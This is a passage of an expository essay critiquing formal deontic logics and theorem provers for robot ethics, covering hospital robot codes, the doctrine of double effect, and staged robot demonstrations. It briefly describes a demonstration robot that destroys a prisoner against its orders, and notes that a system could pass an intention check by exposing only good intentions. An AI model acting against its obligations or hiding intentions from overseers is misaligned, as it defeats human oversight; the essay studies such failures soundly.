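The hospital should therefore choose O\*. Code O falls short because it gives Robot 1 no duty either way about life support.

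Step 4 requires checking whether a particular action is permissible, but these queries compare whole codes. The overseers also learn little from the results, because O\* just requires the two things that lead to the outcome the overseers had rated best.

A contradictory code would also pass this test. If the hospital adopted J\* and O\* together, Robot 1 would have a duty to end life support and a duty not to. Horty's logic doesn't allow conflicting duties, so the code would be inconsistent and every formula would follow from it, including +!!. An engineer should check that a code is consistent before trusting a "yes" from the test.

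### The assumption behind the "yes"

The codes specify what the robots ought to do, while the outcomes depend on what they actually do. To get from one to the other, Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations. An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it has the obligation:

⊙[r]⊙[r]P → [r]P

The proof for O\* then runs as follows:

1. O\* (supposition)
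2. ⊙[R1]¬term and ⊙[R2]¬delay (line 1 and the codes)
3. ⊙[R1]⊙[R1]¬term and ⊙[R2]⊙[R2]¬delay (line 2 and Horty's logic)
4. [R1]¬term and [R2]¬delay (line 3 and the assumption)
5. +!! (line 4 and the rating of outcomes)

Line 3 follows because an obligation in Horty's logic depends on which choices the robot has, not on which one it makes, so every choice guarantees that the obligation holds. But this reasoning applies to any obligation, so every obligation in this logic is stringent. The assumption therefore amounts to saying that the robots do everything they ought to do.

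Bringsjord and colleagues suggest that the assumption has the same form as a well-known theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But the assumption is not a theorem of Horty's logic. If continuing life support is worth 10 and ending it is worth 0, Robot 1 has a stringent obligation to continue it. If Robot 1 ends it anyway, the assumption is false.

The proof shows that the best outcome follows if the robots obey O\*, but it gives no reason to think they will.

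### Hyper

Furbach and colleagues ran the hospital example through Hyper, an existing general-purpose theorem prover. To do this, Furbach and colleagues first translated SDL into description logic, a family of languages for describing categories and relations. A relation r links each world to its ideal worlds:

| SDL | Description logic | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| It ought to be that p | ∀r.p | Everything that r links to this world is a p |
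| It is permitted that p | ∃r.p | Something that r links to this world is a p |
| Every world has an ideal world | ⊤ ⊑ ∃r.⊤ | r links everything to at least one thing |

A second translation turns the result into clauses of the form "if all of these hold, at least one of those holds". Hyper then tries to build a model of the clauses, with a separate branch for each alternative. It closes any branch that contains a contradiction. If every branch closes, the clauses have no model.

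To find out whether O\* guarantees the best outcome, Furbach and colleagues combined O\* with the formula "it is permitted that the best outcome does not come about". Hyper proved that the combination has no model, so O\* does guarantee the best outcome. Further tests showed that the other three codes don't.

This proof does not assume that the robots obey, but its conclusion is weaker. It shows that the best outcome occurs in every ideal world, and therefore that it *ought* to occur. All the formulas would still be true if Robot 1 ended life support in the actual world.

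The method used to check norms for consistency can also test whether a new norm is redundant. The engineer adds the negation of the new norm to the old norms. If the resulting set has no model, the old norms already implied the new one.

### LogiKEy

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, describe LogiKEy, a framework for running many deontic logics with the same tools. It uses higher-order logic, which can make general statements about properties and functions as well as about things. A sentence becomes a property that some worlds have, and each deontic operator becomes its definition in terms of worlds. In Åqvist's system E, for example, O(B/A) becomes:

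*For every world w, if A is true at w, and w is at least as good as every world where A is true, then B is true at w.*

Encoding all of system E in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL takes about 30 lines, and Isabelle/HOL can then call outside provers and the model finder Nitpick. Benzmüller and colleagues also proved that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation into higher-order logic is valid.

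They tested the framework on EU data protection law, where they found the same pattern as in Chisholm's puzzle:

1. A company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them. (This duty comes from an agreement with the customer, not from the data protection law.)
4. The company has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

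In SDL, Nitpick found no model of these sentences, and a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds. The tools also proved that the company must erase Peter's data, that it must keep the data, and that there is an obligation to kill Mary, who doesn't appear in the norms. In system E, Nitpick found a model of the norms and a counter-model to the obligation to kill Mary.

System E avoids the absurd conclusions, but it doesn't imply that the company ought to erase the data. In the best worlds where the law protects the data, the company processes them lawfully and keeps them, so E still implies that it ought not to erase protected data. The missed dose example has the same problem, and a program that acts on these norms needs some form of factual detachment.

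No program can decide every question in higher-order logic, but a formula of propositional modal logic translates into a part of it that a program can always decide. Isabelle passes such problems to specialised solvers. The model finders search only for finite models, so they could not find one for a STIT logic with time that requires infinite models.

### ShadowProver

ShadowProver searches for proofs in DCEC. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord rejected two older ways of doing this with a first-order prover. Treating "knows" and "ought" as ordinary predicates is fast but leads to contradictions like the one about the knife. Encoding the modal logic's whole proof system in first-order logic is accurate, but they call it "excruciatingly slow". This encoding closely resembles the one that Bringsjord and colleagues had recommended to readers who wanted to check the hospital example themselves.

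ShadowProver instead alternates between first-order proof and modal rules. Suppose the care robot believes that it missed Ann's dose, and believes that it ought to report to the nurse if it missed the dose. It also has a rule that if reporting is its goal, it drives to the nurses' station. To prove that it drives there, the program works like this:

1. It replaces each modal formula with a letter: a for the first belief, b for the second, and g for the goal of reporting. With d for "the robot drives to the nurses' station", the first-order prover receives a, b and g → d. It can't prove d.
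2. The program returns to the original formulas and applies the modal rules. The rule that takes an agent from these two beliefs to a goal adds the goal of reporting.
3. It replaces the modal formulas again. The prover now has a, b, g and g → d, and proves d.

If a round adds nothing new, the program reports failure. But the algorithm that Govindarajulu and colleagues give may never reach that point, because beliefs carry over to every later moment, so each round can add more of them. A single call to the first-order prover may also run forever.

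### How the three compare

| | Hyper | LogiKEy | ShadowProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logics | SDL without quantifiers | Many deontic logics, with or without quantifiers | DCEC |
| Does the search always end? | Yes | Only for some logics | No |
| Published speed | 0.048 seconds for the hospital example, or 2.596 with part of the translation | Milliseconds for the contradiction in the data example; a 20-second limit on searches | No comparison with other provers; the next section gives times for the doctrine of double effect |
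| Output | A refutation of the translated clauses | A list of the premises used, a proof in steps, or a counter-model | Modal steps that people can follow, with resolution proofs between them |

These times don't show which program is faster, because the problems are different. The only direct comparison is with Pellet, a program for description logic, which Furbach and colleagues report took 2.548 seconds on the hospital example. Hyper's times date from 2014 and come from a problem with two robots and two actions, so they are a poor guide to how long a full norm base would take on current hardware.

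A proof can let another program check the reasoning, or it can explain the result to a person. Benzmüller and colleagues note that many tools produce only proofs meant for programs, if they produce proofs at all. If the care robot refuses to unlock the drug cabinet, the nurse needs a proof that explains why. Isabelle's short proofs at least list the norms and facts they depend on, which may be enough to find a mistake.

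Govindarajulu and colleagues require any prover used in ethics to give understandable explanations, and they acknowledge that their algorithm meets only some of their requirements. Its first-order steps use resolution, a hard-to-read style of proof that Bringsjord and colleagues had rejected in 2006.

### Before the robot starts and while it works

People run the four hospital queries once, as a design-time check before they switch the robots on. Step 4 of the method is a run-time check, which the robot's program repeats before every action.

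At design time, a search can run all night and people can assist it, but the result covers only the situations the engineers have modelled. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program for car controllers works at this stage, as does a method that Benzmüller and colleagues describe for verifying that an unmanned aircraft follows the Rules of the Air.

At run time, the program can use the latest facts, but it may have only seconds to find a proof, and many of the facts come from sensors. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a robot would need no more than about four million formulas, and thought that provers could already handle that many quickly enough. But a prover can run forever on even a few formulas if they contain quantifiers.

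In LogiKEy's design for run-time use, a planner suggests an action and a separate reasoner checks it before the robot carries it out. The planner can be a neural network, because the reasoner checks only the suggested action. Benzmüller and colleagues take the data protection example as evidence that a machine can reason about violations at run time. But they ran the example in a proof assistant and leave use in cars and robots to future work.

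Govindarajulu and Bringsjord likewise propose a layer of proof that can check another AI system of any architecture, either in advance or as it runs, provided that the system exposes a few parameters of its model. This condition could be hard to meet. For example, a check on intentions needs an accurate record of what the system intends. If the record doesn't match what drives the robot, the layer may approve an action it should have blocked.

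### The argument from proof to trust

Bringsjord and colleagues' main argument for all this work is that proof earns more trust than testing. It has four premises:

1. People need good grounds to trust a robot's software before they give it power over life and death.
2. There are only two ways to get such grounds, testing and proof.
3. Testing is unreliable, because software can succeed in every trial and then fail.
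4. Proof is reliable, because a valid proof from true premises can't have a false conclusion.

They conclude that a logic-based approach is very promising, though they don't rule out others. Bringsjord's slides went further: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." (Enumerative induction means generalising from observed cases.)

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second leaves out measures that make trust in the software less important. For example, a hospital could install a life-support switch that no robot can operate.

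Tests can be good evidence, although the third premise is right that they never guarantee success. If a robot completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, engineers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once per 1,000 attempts, as long as the trials resemble real use. This condition is hardest to meet for rare emergencies, so proof has the clearest advantage there.

The fourth premise is true, but somebody has to establish the premises of the proof itself. For many of them, such as "the camera can recognise an empty pill compartment" and "the wheels stop on command", the main evidence comes from testing. So proof can't replace testing, but it does give engineers a list of specific claims to test, and testing those claims is easier than testing the robot's behaviour in every situation it might meet.

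Engineers could also replace part of the assumption about obedience with a proof about the robot's software. They could route every motor command through a small program and prove that it never passes on a command without a proof that the action is permitted. Robot 1's software then couldn't end its patient's life support without a proof of permission. But this would not ensure that Robot 2 delivered the drug on time, since a program that only blocks commands can't make a robot act.

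### False premises

Gordon Briggs objects that a perfect reasoner isn't enough. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that a robot still has to turn its perceptions and background knowledge into the facts that the reasoner needs, and that errors at this stage can make it act wrongly. To isolate the problem, he imagines a robot with a single rule, that it must not knock down a tower of drink cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The operator doesn't own the red tower but wants it down:

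| The robot | The operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule but not the effects of driving | Lines it up with the red tower and orders it to go straight | It knocks the tower down |
| Also knows the effects of driving, and believes the operator | Tells it that its sensor is faulty and the tower is green | It knocks the tower down |
| Trusts its own working sensors over the operator | Claims that the owner has given him the tower | It knocks the tower down |
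| Stops believing anyone who orders something forbidden | Gives a forbidden order by mistake and tries to explain | It won't listen |

In all four cases, the robot's ethical reasoning is correct but starts from false premises. These premises come from missing knowledge or from what people say, but a camera can also produce false premises, as it did for Waldner and colleagues' robot arm.

The objection limits what a proof guarantees, but it is not a reason to prefer testing to proof, because bad information can mislead any robot, including one that has learned from examples. A robot that acts on proofs is easier to investigate after an accident, because its log contains every premise it used and engineers can look for the false one.

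DCEC's cautious communication rule would prevent some of the tricks, since the robot wouldn't take the operator's word about the tower's colour or owner. But the robot would then have to decide when to accept what people tell it, or it would be as useless as the last robot in the table.

Briggs suggests that before refusing to cooperate, the robot should ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order would break it, and still wants to go ahead. If a nurse sends the care robot down the corridor and the route leads through Mary's room, the robot can point this out, and the nurse will probably correct the order.

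Missing knowledge about effects is harder to deal with. One tower may stand behind another, or fall into it, and each new ability gives the robot more ways to cause damage. Even if the engineer writes all the rules, the robot may spend so long working out possible tricks that it never acts. Briggs connects this with the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without considering all of them. With the event calculus, the engineer doesn't have to list what each event leaves unchanged, but still has to list what it changes.

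Two safeguards that Arkin proposed for military robots could help. One lets an operator override the ethical governor after entering credentials, which the system keeps for later review. The other is a "guilt" counter that goes up when the robot learns it has acted wrongly, making it more cautious. But the counter can't prevent the first mistake, and the override gives the final decision to the operator, who is the source of the danger in Briggs's first three cases.

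### Writing the code

False premises can also come from the ethical code itself. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their method can't work if people can't formulate such a code. They recommend against using robots in life-or-death situations unless ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles clearly in English or another natural language.

Even a clear principle may contain vague words. Code O forbids delaying the pain medication but doesn't specify how many minutes count as a delay. Benzmüller and colleagues point out that legal texts often leave such terms open on purpose. LogiKEy leaves the vagueness in place but lets experts try different interpretations and see what each implies. An engineer could set the limit at five minutes, then at twenty, and check whether each is compatible with Robot 2's other duties.

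A translation can also look right and still be wrong. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch a formula for it:

∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙[x]¬p))

In words, if a state of affairs p would injure a human, every robot ought to see to it that p doesn't happen. But in Horty's logic, an agent can always do what it ought to do. If George is already falling and the care robot is at the far end of the corridor, the formula gives the robot a duty it can't fulfil, which contradicts that principle. An engineer could limit the law to injuries the robot can prevent, but the contradiction would return if George and Tom fell at the same time and the robot could catch only one.

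## One check worked through: the doctrine of double effect

A law against letting anyone come to harm gives no guidance to a robot that will harm somebody whatever it does. The doctrine of double effect is a principle for such cases. It sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). For example, many people think a doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that also shortens her life, but may not kill her to end the pain.

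Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the doctrine as a set of conditions in DCEC, the calculus of obligation, belief and events, and tested two dilemmas against them. They chose the doctrine partly because many legal systems use it and partly because people seem to judge by it. In a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, many participants, whatever their backgrounds, made choices that fitted the doctrine. That is a reason to expect people to accept a robot that follows the doctrine, though it doesn't show that the doctrine is right.

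### The conditions

An agent may perform an action if:

- F1: the action is not forbidden.
- F2: the net utility of its effects, up to a time limit H, is above a threshold γ.
- F3a: the agent intends at least one good effect.
- F3b: the agent intends no bad effect.
- F4: no bad effect is a means to a good effect.
- F5: if there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a different situation and not have to act.

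Effects are fluents, conditions that events can start or end. A function μ gives each fluent a utility at each moment. A fluent is good if its utility is positive and bad if its utility is negative. The 2017 program checks F1 to F4 but not F5.

F4 needs a definition of "means", which the event calculus doesn't supply. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's idea is to remove the things involved in the bad effect and see whether the good effect still comes about:

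1. List every name in the bad effect. For "Tom is dead", the list is just Tom.
2. Delete every formula in Γ that mentions anything on the list.
3. If the remaining formulas prove that the good effect does not come about, the bad effect was a means to it.

In their example, someone throws a stone at a window. Without the formulas about the stone, it no longer follows that the window breaks, so the throw is a means to breaking it.

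The printed definition deletes the wrong formulas. ⊗(Γ, θ) is already the set of formulas in Γ that do *not* mention anything in θ, but the definition then tests Γ − ⊗(Γ, θ), which contains only the formulas that mention something in θ, here the stone. Testing ⊗(Γ, θ) by itself would match the explanation.

### Switching and pushing

A runaway trolley is heading along track 1 towards two people, at positions 4 and 5. It moves one position per time step. In the first scenario, the agent can switch it at position 3 onto track 2, where it will kill a man at position 3. In the second scenario, there is no switch, but the agent can push the man onto track 1 at position 3. The trolley will kill him and stop.

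Each death has utility −1, everything else has utility 0, and γ is 0.5. The agent has a duty to save the two people, and a DCEC rule turns this duty into an intention. The theorem prover ShadowProver checked F1, F3a and F3b, and a simulation of the trolley's movements helped compute F2.

| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 seconds | 0.602 seconds |
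| Simulation with the action | 1.116 seconds | 0.801 seconds |
| F1, F2, F3a and F3b | Pass | Pass |
| F4 | Pass, in 0.49 seconds | Fail, in 0.055 seconds |
| Verdict | Allowed | Not allowed |

Only F4 separates the two cases. If the program deletes every formula about the man on track 2, the trolley still changes tracks and the two people still live, so his death is a side effect. If it deletes every formula about the man beside track 1, the push disappears too. The trolley then kills the two people, so the man's death counts as a means to saving them.

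F1, F3a and F3b took 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together, which brings the total to about 4.2 seconds. The tests ran on 2017 hardware, but the modeled world contained only one trolley and hardly any other facts.

### What "not forbidden" means

In the preprint, F1 is Γ ⊬ ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬happens(action(a, α), t)), where σ describes the situation. The extra negation in front of O lets forbidden actions pass. Removing it repairs the test and gives weak permission. Changing ⊬ to ⊢ instead also repairs the test, but requires a proof that there is no prohibition.

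| What Γ contains | Γ ⊬ ¬O(…), as printed | Γ ⊬ O(…) | Γ ⊢ ¬O(…) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prohibition on the action | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A statement that the action is not prohibited | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Nothing about the action | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's IJCAI conference version also explains F1 as "not forbidden". The conference's web text omits the displayed formula, so a programmer working from that text has to write the test from the explanation. Both versions also list ¬O(a, t, σ, ¬φ) under the heading "Prohibitions", although this formula means there is no prohibition, so the mistake in F1 is probably more than a typo.

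Their follow-up paper, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, expresses "not forbidden" by a formula of the form ¬O(…), which favours the last column. But DCEC can rarely prove that an action isn't prohibited, so an engineer who chose that test would have to list every action that isn't prohibited. Weak permission is easier to use and fits the wording of F1 equally well. If Γ contains no norm about switching or pushing, the printed test and weak permission agree, so the error doesn't show in the trolley results.

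Both repaired tests can also miss a relevant prohibition, because they check only for one whose condition is exactly σ, and DCEC has no rule for deriving one obligation from another. A general ban on pushing people, with no condition about trolleys, would therefore not make the push fail F1.

### Deaths that never happen

F2 requires that

Σ (Σ μ(f, y) for each f that the action starts − Σ μ(f, y) for each f that it ends) > γ,

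where the outer sum runs over each moment y after the action, up to H. Switching the trolley starts one death and ends none. The two people on track 1 were never dead, so the action can't end their deaths, and the formula gives no credit for preventing them. With the published utilities, the sum could be positive only if the action brought somebody back to life. Read literally, both actions fail F2. They also fail F3a, which looks for good effects among the same fluents.

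The program presumably compared two simulations, one with the action and one without it. One death instead of two is a gain of 1, which is above 0.5. An engineer could repair F2 and F3a by defining an action's effects as the differences between the two simulations.

The repaired F2 would still depend heavily on H, because it counts each death again at every later moment. Suppose people are dead from the moment the trolley reaches them. Then the two people on track 1 die at times 4 and 5, the man on track 2 dies at time 6, and the pushed man dies at time 3.

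| Time limit H | Do nothing | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 6 | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| 10 | −13 | −5 | −8 |

With a time limit of 5, pushing is no better than doing nothing and fails F2, while switching appears to kill no one. With a limit of 6 or more, both pass. The threshold of 0.5 therefore means little unless the engineer also justifies the time limit.

### Where the good intention comes from

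The agent's stated duty is that neither of the two people is ever dead. DCEC does not allow this duty, because its grammar only covers duties to act or refrain from acting. A duty to switch the trolley would fit the grammar but would not satisfy F3a. The agent would then intend to switch, and F3a requires it to intend an effect, such as one of the people not being dead at time 10.

Even with a wider grammar, a step is missing. The agent intends that there be no time at which the person is dead, but DCEC has no rule for deriving an intention about time 10 from this. An engineer could add a rule that agents intend whatever follows logically from their intentions, but the rule must not extend to whatever the agent *believes* will follow. With that extension, an agent that believes the two people will live only if the man on track 2 dies would intend his death. Switching would then fail F3b,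 and the doctrine's distinction between intended and foreseen harm would disappear.

### The man or his death

F4 removes the man, although the doctrine is about his death. Someone who pushes him could say they need only his body on the track and would be glad if he survived. If the program removed only his death, the trolley would still stop, and the push would pass the check. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the main criticisms of the doctrine.

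Removing the man avoids the problem, and Quinn (1989) offers a philosophical case for doing something similar. *Actions, intentions, and consequences* defends a version of the doctrine that counts against choosing to affect someone directly when this will harm them, even if the harm itself is unintended. In Quinn's view, such a choice treats the victim as available for one's own purposes.

But F4 tests only whether the formulas that mention the man make a difference. Suppose the man on track 2 is a signalman who unlocked the switch that morning. If the program deletes every formula about him, the switch stays locked and the two people die. His death then counts as a means to saving them, though it does nothing to help, so the agent is forbidden to switch.

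Medicine is harder to handle because the good and bad effects often happen to the same person. Suppose the care robot can give Ann a painkiller that makes her drowsy. Removing Ann also removes the dose. If the engineer has written the benefit as "Ann is comfortable", and the program treats fluents as false unless something starts them, the benefit disappears too. Ann's drowsiness then counts as a means to her comfort, and F4 forbids the painkiller. If the engineer has instead written the benefit as the end of "Ann is in pain", nothing makes that fluent true either, so the benefit remains and F4 allows the painkiller. A care robot would usually face cases where two events involve the same object, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition becomes unintuitive in such cases.

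Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) instead represent each situation as a causal model in HERA, a software library for robots that includes double effect among several ethical principles. A program can change one fact in a causal model and recalculate the rest, so the result need not depend on which formulas mention Ann. The engineer would still have to decide whether to change the man's death or his presence on the track.

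Another proposal is to drop F4. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows an agent to act even if the harm helps to cause the good, as long as the agent doesn't intend the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that their formalisation covers this doctrine too. But F4 blocks the cases that Kamm wanted to allow. Without F4, the program would approve the push, because the push passes every other test.

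### The missing condition

F5 concerns what the agent would do in a situation it isn't in. The ordinary conditional (→) can't express this, because it is true whenever its first part is false. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left F5 out of their first paper because reasoning about counterfactual conditionals takes a great deal of computation.

Their follow-up paper divides F5 into a desire and a belief. The agent must desire a situation in which it has a permitted action with no bad effects, and must believe that it would not perform the harmful action in such a situation. To prove "if p were true, q would be", the program looks for a subset of its premises that is consistent with p and, together with p, implies q. The desire took about 0.78 seconds to prove. The belief took 8.378 seconds, roughly twice as long as the whole earlier trolley test. In the worst case, the program has to search every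 subset, and a set of 39 formulas has about 550 billion subsets.

The rule also allows too many proofs, because any suitable subset of the premises will do. Suppose a robot knows that dropping a vase breaks it, and that this vase is not broken. It can prove from the first fact alone that the vase would be broken if the robot had dropped it, and from the second alone that it would not be. An agent could therefore pass F5 and still be able to prove that it would push the man in any situation. Other theories of these conditionals avoid this by keeping as many of the premises as possible, or by considering only the most similar possible worlds.

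Bringsjord's laboratory later extended the formalisation to self-sacrifice, because the standard doctrine doesn't account for people's judgments about cases where the agent could give up its own life instead.

### Access to intentions

Behaviour alone isn't enough to check F3. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars with the same utilities and the same available actions, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. Only the car that hasn't learned to like killing dogs complies with the doctrine.

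They therefore require any system under test to expose its intentions and prohibitions. They also reject inferring intentions from utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility, but most people don't expect to win it and so don't intend to. They conclude that no one can verify a system whose inner workings are completely hidden. Such a system could report its intentions in words, but the check would then depend on those reports being truthful.

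F3b makes this worse because it requires only that the program cannot prove a bad intention. A system that exposes one good intention and leaves out the bad ones passes both F3a and F3b. The check must therefore require a *complete* record of intentions.

A classical planner comes closest to meeting it, since somebody gives it an explicit goal. But a goal is only part of what people mean by intention. If the plan involves killing a guard to reach a door, the guard's death is a step in the plan and not part of the goal, so F3b would not flag it. F4 would have to, using a separate definition of means for planners. That definition counts an effect as a means if one action needs it and a *later* action produces the good effect. Read strictly, this excludes a plan in which the guard's death directly enables the final action.

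Intentions are harder to identify in learned systems, many of which are trained to maximise a reward and have no explicit goal to inspect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest adding goal states to such a model, but these would count as the system's intentions only if they guided its behaviour. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that intentions are easy to determine in agents built from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, whereas learned agents plan implicitly. It proposes an "intention quotient", which measures how close the agent comes to making an outcome as likely as it can.

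This measure could help investigators after an accident, but it doesn't fit the doctrine well. Switching the trolley makes the death of the man on track 2 as likely as possible, so the agent would get the highest score for killing him as well as for saving the other two. To tell the two outcomes apart, investigators would need to see what the agent does when it can save the two people without killing anyone. The dog-hating car would need a similar test, on a road where it could easily avoid the dog.

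Language models let engineers state the doctrine without formalising it. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", with an article that forbids intending harm as a means or an end but may allow foreseen side effects. A model that follows this article could approve Ann's painkiller however the engineer describes her relief. But the article doesn't define "means" or set a threshold, so the model has to supply both, and an overseer would still need to know what the model intends.

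## What robots have been shown to do

The trolley cases and the studies of driving rules and of the drone in a windy city ran only in simulation. Researchers have also tried ethical reasoning on physical robots, mostly small humanoids. In 2026, researchers tried it on a simulated arm that must determine from camera images whether it is obeying the law.

A robot can run on a deontic calculus and still use only the parts that deal with knowledge or intention. One way to test whether its obligations matter is to ask whether it would reach different conclusions or act differently if every formula about them were deleted.

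### A robot that takes revenge

Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (2014), Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues defined it in DCEC\* and staged it with two physical robots. The slides by Bringsjord and Giancola reproduce the definition and the story.

Robert, a small Nao humanoid, has orders to detain enemy robots called "sparkbots" without harming them. In the story, sparkbots have knocked Robert over before, and Robert now has a lasting desire to destroy them. In the first sequence, Robert catches a sparkbot, proves that it ought not to destroy its prisoner, and destroys the prisoner anyway. In the second, a layered ethical reasoner connected to the operating system controls Robert, and Robert resists the desire.

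Robert's act counts as akratic if a program can derive all of the following from the robot's stored knowledge:

1. The robot believes that it ought to do something else.
2. It desires to do the forbidden act.
3. Doing the forbidden act rules out doing the obligatory one.
4. The robot knows this.
5. It intends the forbidden act and does not intend the obligatory one.
6. It does the forbidden act.
7. The act is provable with the desire among the premises, and not provable without it.
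8. Afterwards, the robot believes that it ought to have done the obligatory act.

Without the obligations in conditions 1 and 8, the program would find only that a robot wanted to destroy something and did. In the first sequence, however, the obligation affects the diagnosis but not the robot's behaviour.

The definition conflicts with DCEC's rule R14, which would normally give Robert the intention that condition 5 requires it to lack. Condition 7 can also make the program miss an akratic act, because if Robert had a second sufficient motive, such as self-defence, the act would still be provable without the desire for revenge.

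The researchers suggest that a robot could come to take revenge by accident, although no engineer would program it to do so. Robert is at first a rescue robot with a module for self-defence. Its handlers later add a module for managing detainees, after checking it and finding no problems. Each module is harmless alone, but together they produce the attack. This is the most useful part of the story, because engineers often test parts separately and then combine them.

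Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, propose that every robot's operating system should check all its modules together. They illustrate this with a care robot:

1. The robot ought to take care of the patient's needs. (from an empathy module)
2. The patient needs money, and the robot has no legal way to get any.
3. To take care of a patient who needs money, the robot must give money, and to give it, the robot must have it.
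4. The robot can get money only by selling drugs or by some legal activity.
5. Selling drugs is illegal, and the robot is forbidden to do anything illegal.

Each module passes a check on its own, but when Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave the combined premises to SNARK, a general-purpose theorem prover, it found an inconsistency.

The premises as printed are consistent in SDL, however. They allow the robot to sell drugs in the actual world while, in every ideal world, the patient needs no money and nobody breaks the law. The robot then violates the ban, but the premises don't contradict each other. An engineer has to add the assumption that the patient's need and the robot's lack of legal options also hold in the ideal worlds. The duty of care then implies a duty to sell drugs, which contradicts the ban. This assumption is reasonable for facts the robot can't change, but the check depends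 on it.

People wrote Robert's orders, desire and modules. ShadowProver did the reasoning, according to Bringsjord's laboratory, the RAIR Lab. The two sequences show that the definition can run on a robot, but not how often the ethical reasoner would succeed, because the researchers staged one story and chose its ending.

### The dumbing pill

The laboratory's best-known demonstration took place a year later. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had proposed a test of self-consciousness in which three robots each receive one of five pills, three of them harmless and two "dumbing" pills that make a robot unable to speak. The tester gives two robots the dumbing pills and the third a harmless one, then asks each robot which pill it received and requires it to prove its answer.

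In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues ran the test first in a simulator and then on three Nao robots. The researchers tapped sensors on the physical robots' heads in place of giving them pills, and had secretly muted two of the robots. When the tester asked "Which pill did you receive?", each robot tried to prove that it had not taken a dumbing pill, failed, and tried to say "I don't know". Only the third robot heard itself speak. It added this fact to its knowledge, tried the proof again, and announced that it now knew the answer.

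Let d stand for "the third robot, R3, takes a dumbing pill at t₂" and s for "R3 speaks at t₄". The core of the proof is short:

1. K(R3, t₄, d → ¬s) (premise: everyone knows that the pill prevents speech)
2. K(R3, t₄, s) (R3 heard itself)
3. K(R3, t₄, ¬d) (lines 1 and 2, reasoning inside K)

No line contains an obligation. The other premises don't either, since they state only the order of the moments and that R3 took one kind of pill or the other. The argument would therefore be the same if the calculus had no obligation operator, O.

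People did part of what the story credits to the robots. In the simulator, a person typed the question as a formula and had to type it again after the first answer. The researchers' version of the prover had no perception operator, so they replaced the whole process of hearing and recognising a voice with a ready-made formula stating that R3 had spoken. With the physical robots, a language program turned the English question into a formula using two assumptions chosen for this case, one of which was that a robot that receives a pill also takes it.

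The Robot Report's *Robot passes self awareness test* describes a demonstration for the press before the conference. Bringsjord and colleagues do not say how many times they ran the test, but the two muted robots serve as a small control, since they ran the same program and could not complete the proof without hearing themselves.

News stories treated the result as a sign of self-consciousness. REINS, a research project in Utrecht, called this "a gross exaggeration" in its reply, *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* (2015). It pointed out that the robots solved a familiar kind of logic puzzle and only had to remember what they had said. In the original paper, Bringsjord denies that the robots are self-conscious and explains that the aim is to build machines that pass tests of mental ability.

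The test is relevant to norms because a robot needs thoughts about itself before it can apply a norm to itself. If the care robot doesn't realise that it is unit 7, it can't act on unit 7's duties. An earlier simulated robot from the same laboratory, Cogito, used such thoughts to recognise its reflection and wipe a red mark off its forehead. Cogito's premises cover knowledge, belief, desire and intention, but again not obligation. In 2022 the laboratory introduced another physical robot, PERI.2, as part of its research on measuring machines by tests of intelligence, which a robot could pass without having any norms to follow.

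### Two soldiers and one medical kit

A robot may have to choose between its obligations. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol encountered this problem with physical robots that used no deontic logic. Winfield (2025) recalls experiments with small wheeled e-puck robots and then with Naos. A second robot played a human walking towards a danger zone representing a hole in the ground. The "ethical" robot noticed the danger, left its own path and intercepted the other robot in every run of the trial he describes. But when two "humans" were in danger at once, the RAIR Lab recounts, the robot could fail to decide which to save and so save neither.

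The RAIR Lab responded with a simulated robot that has to give a medical kit to every injured soldier and finds two injured soldiers but only one kit. People encoded the obligations in DCEC\*, and the program then works like this:

1. It recognises that it cannot meet both obligations in the ordinary way.
2. It looks for a creative solution, such as cutting the kit in half.
3. If a solution satisfies the obligations well enough, it adopts it.
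4. Otherwise, it forces itself to choose one soldier.

This design needs obligations, because without them there would be no dilemma to recognise. But the evidence is a video, with no published proof and no series of trials.

The calculus also can't account for the last two steps by itself. In DCEC, the robot either gives a soldier the kit or doesn't, so judging "well enough" requires a measure of partial success from outside the calculus. DCEC doesn't rank duties either, so other code must break the tie, which is easy because a program can pick a soldier at random. Deciding whether splitting the only kit would help both soldiers or waste it is harder, and depends on medical facts that somebody has to supply.

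### The hijacked robot

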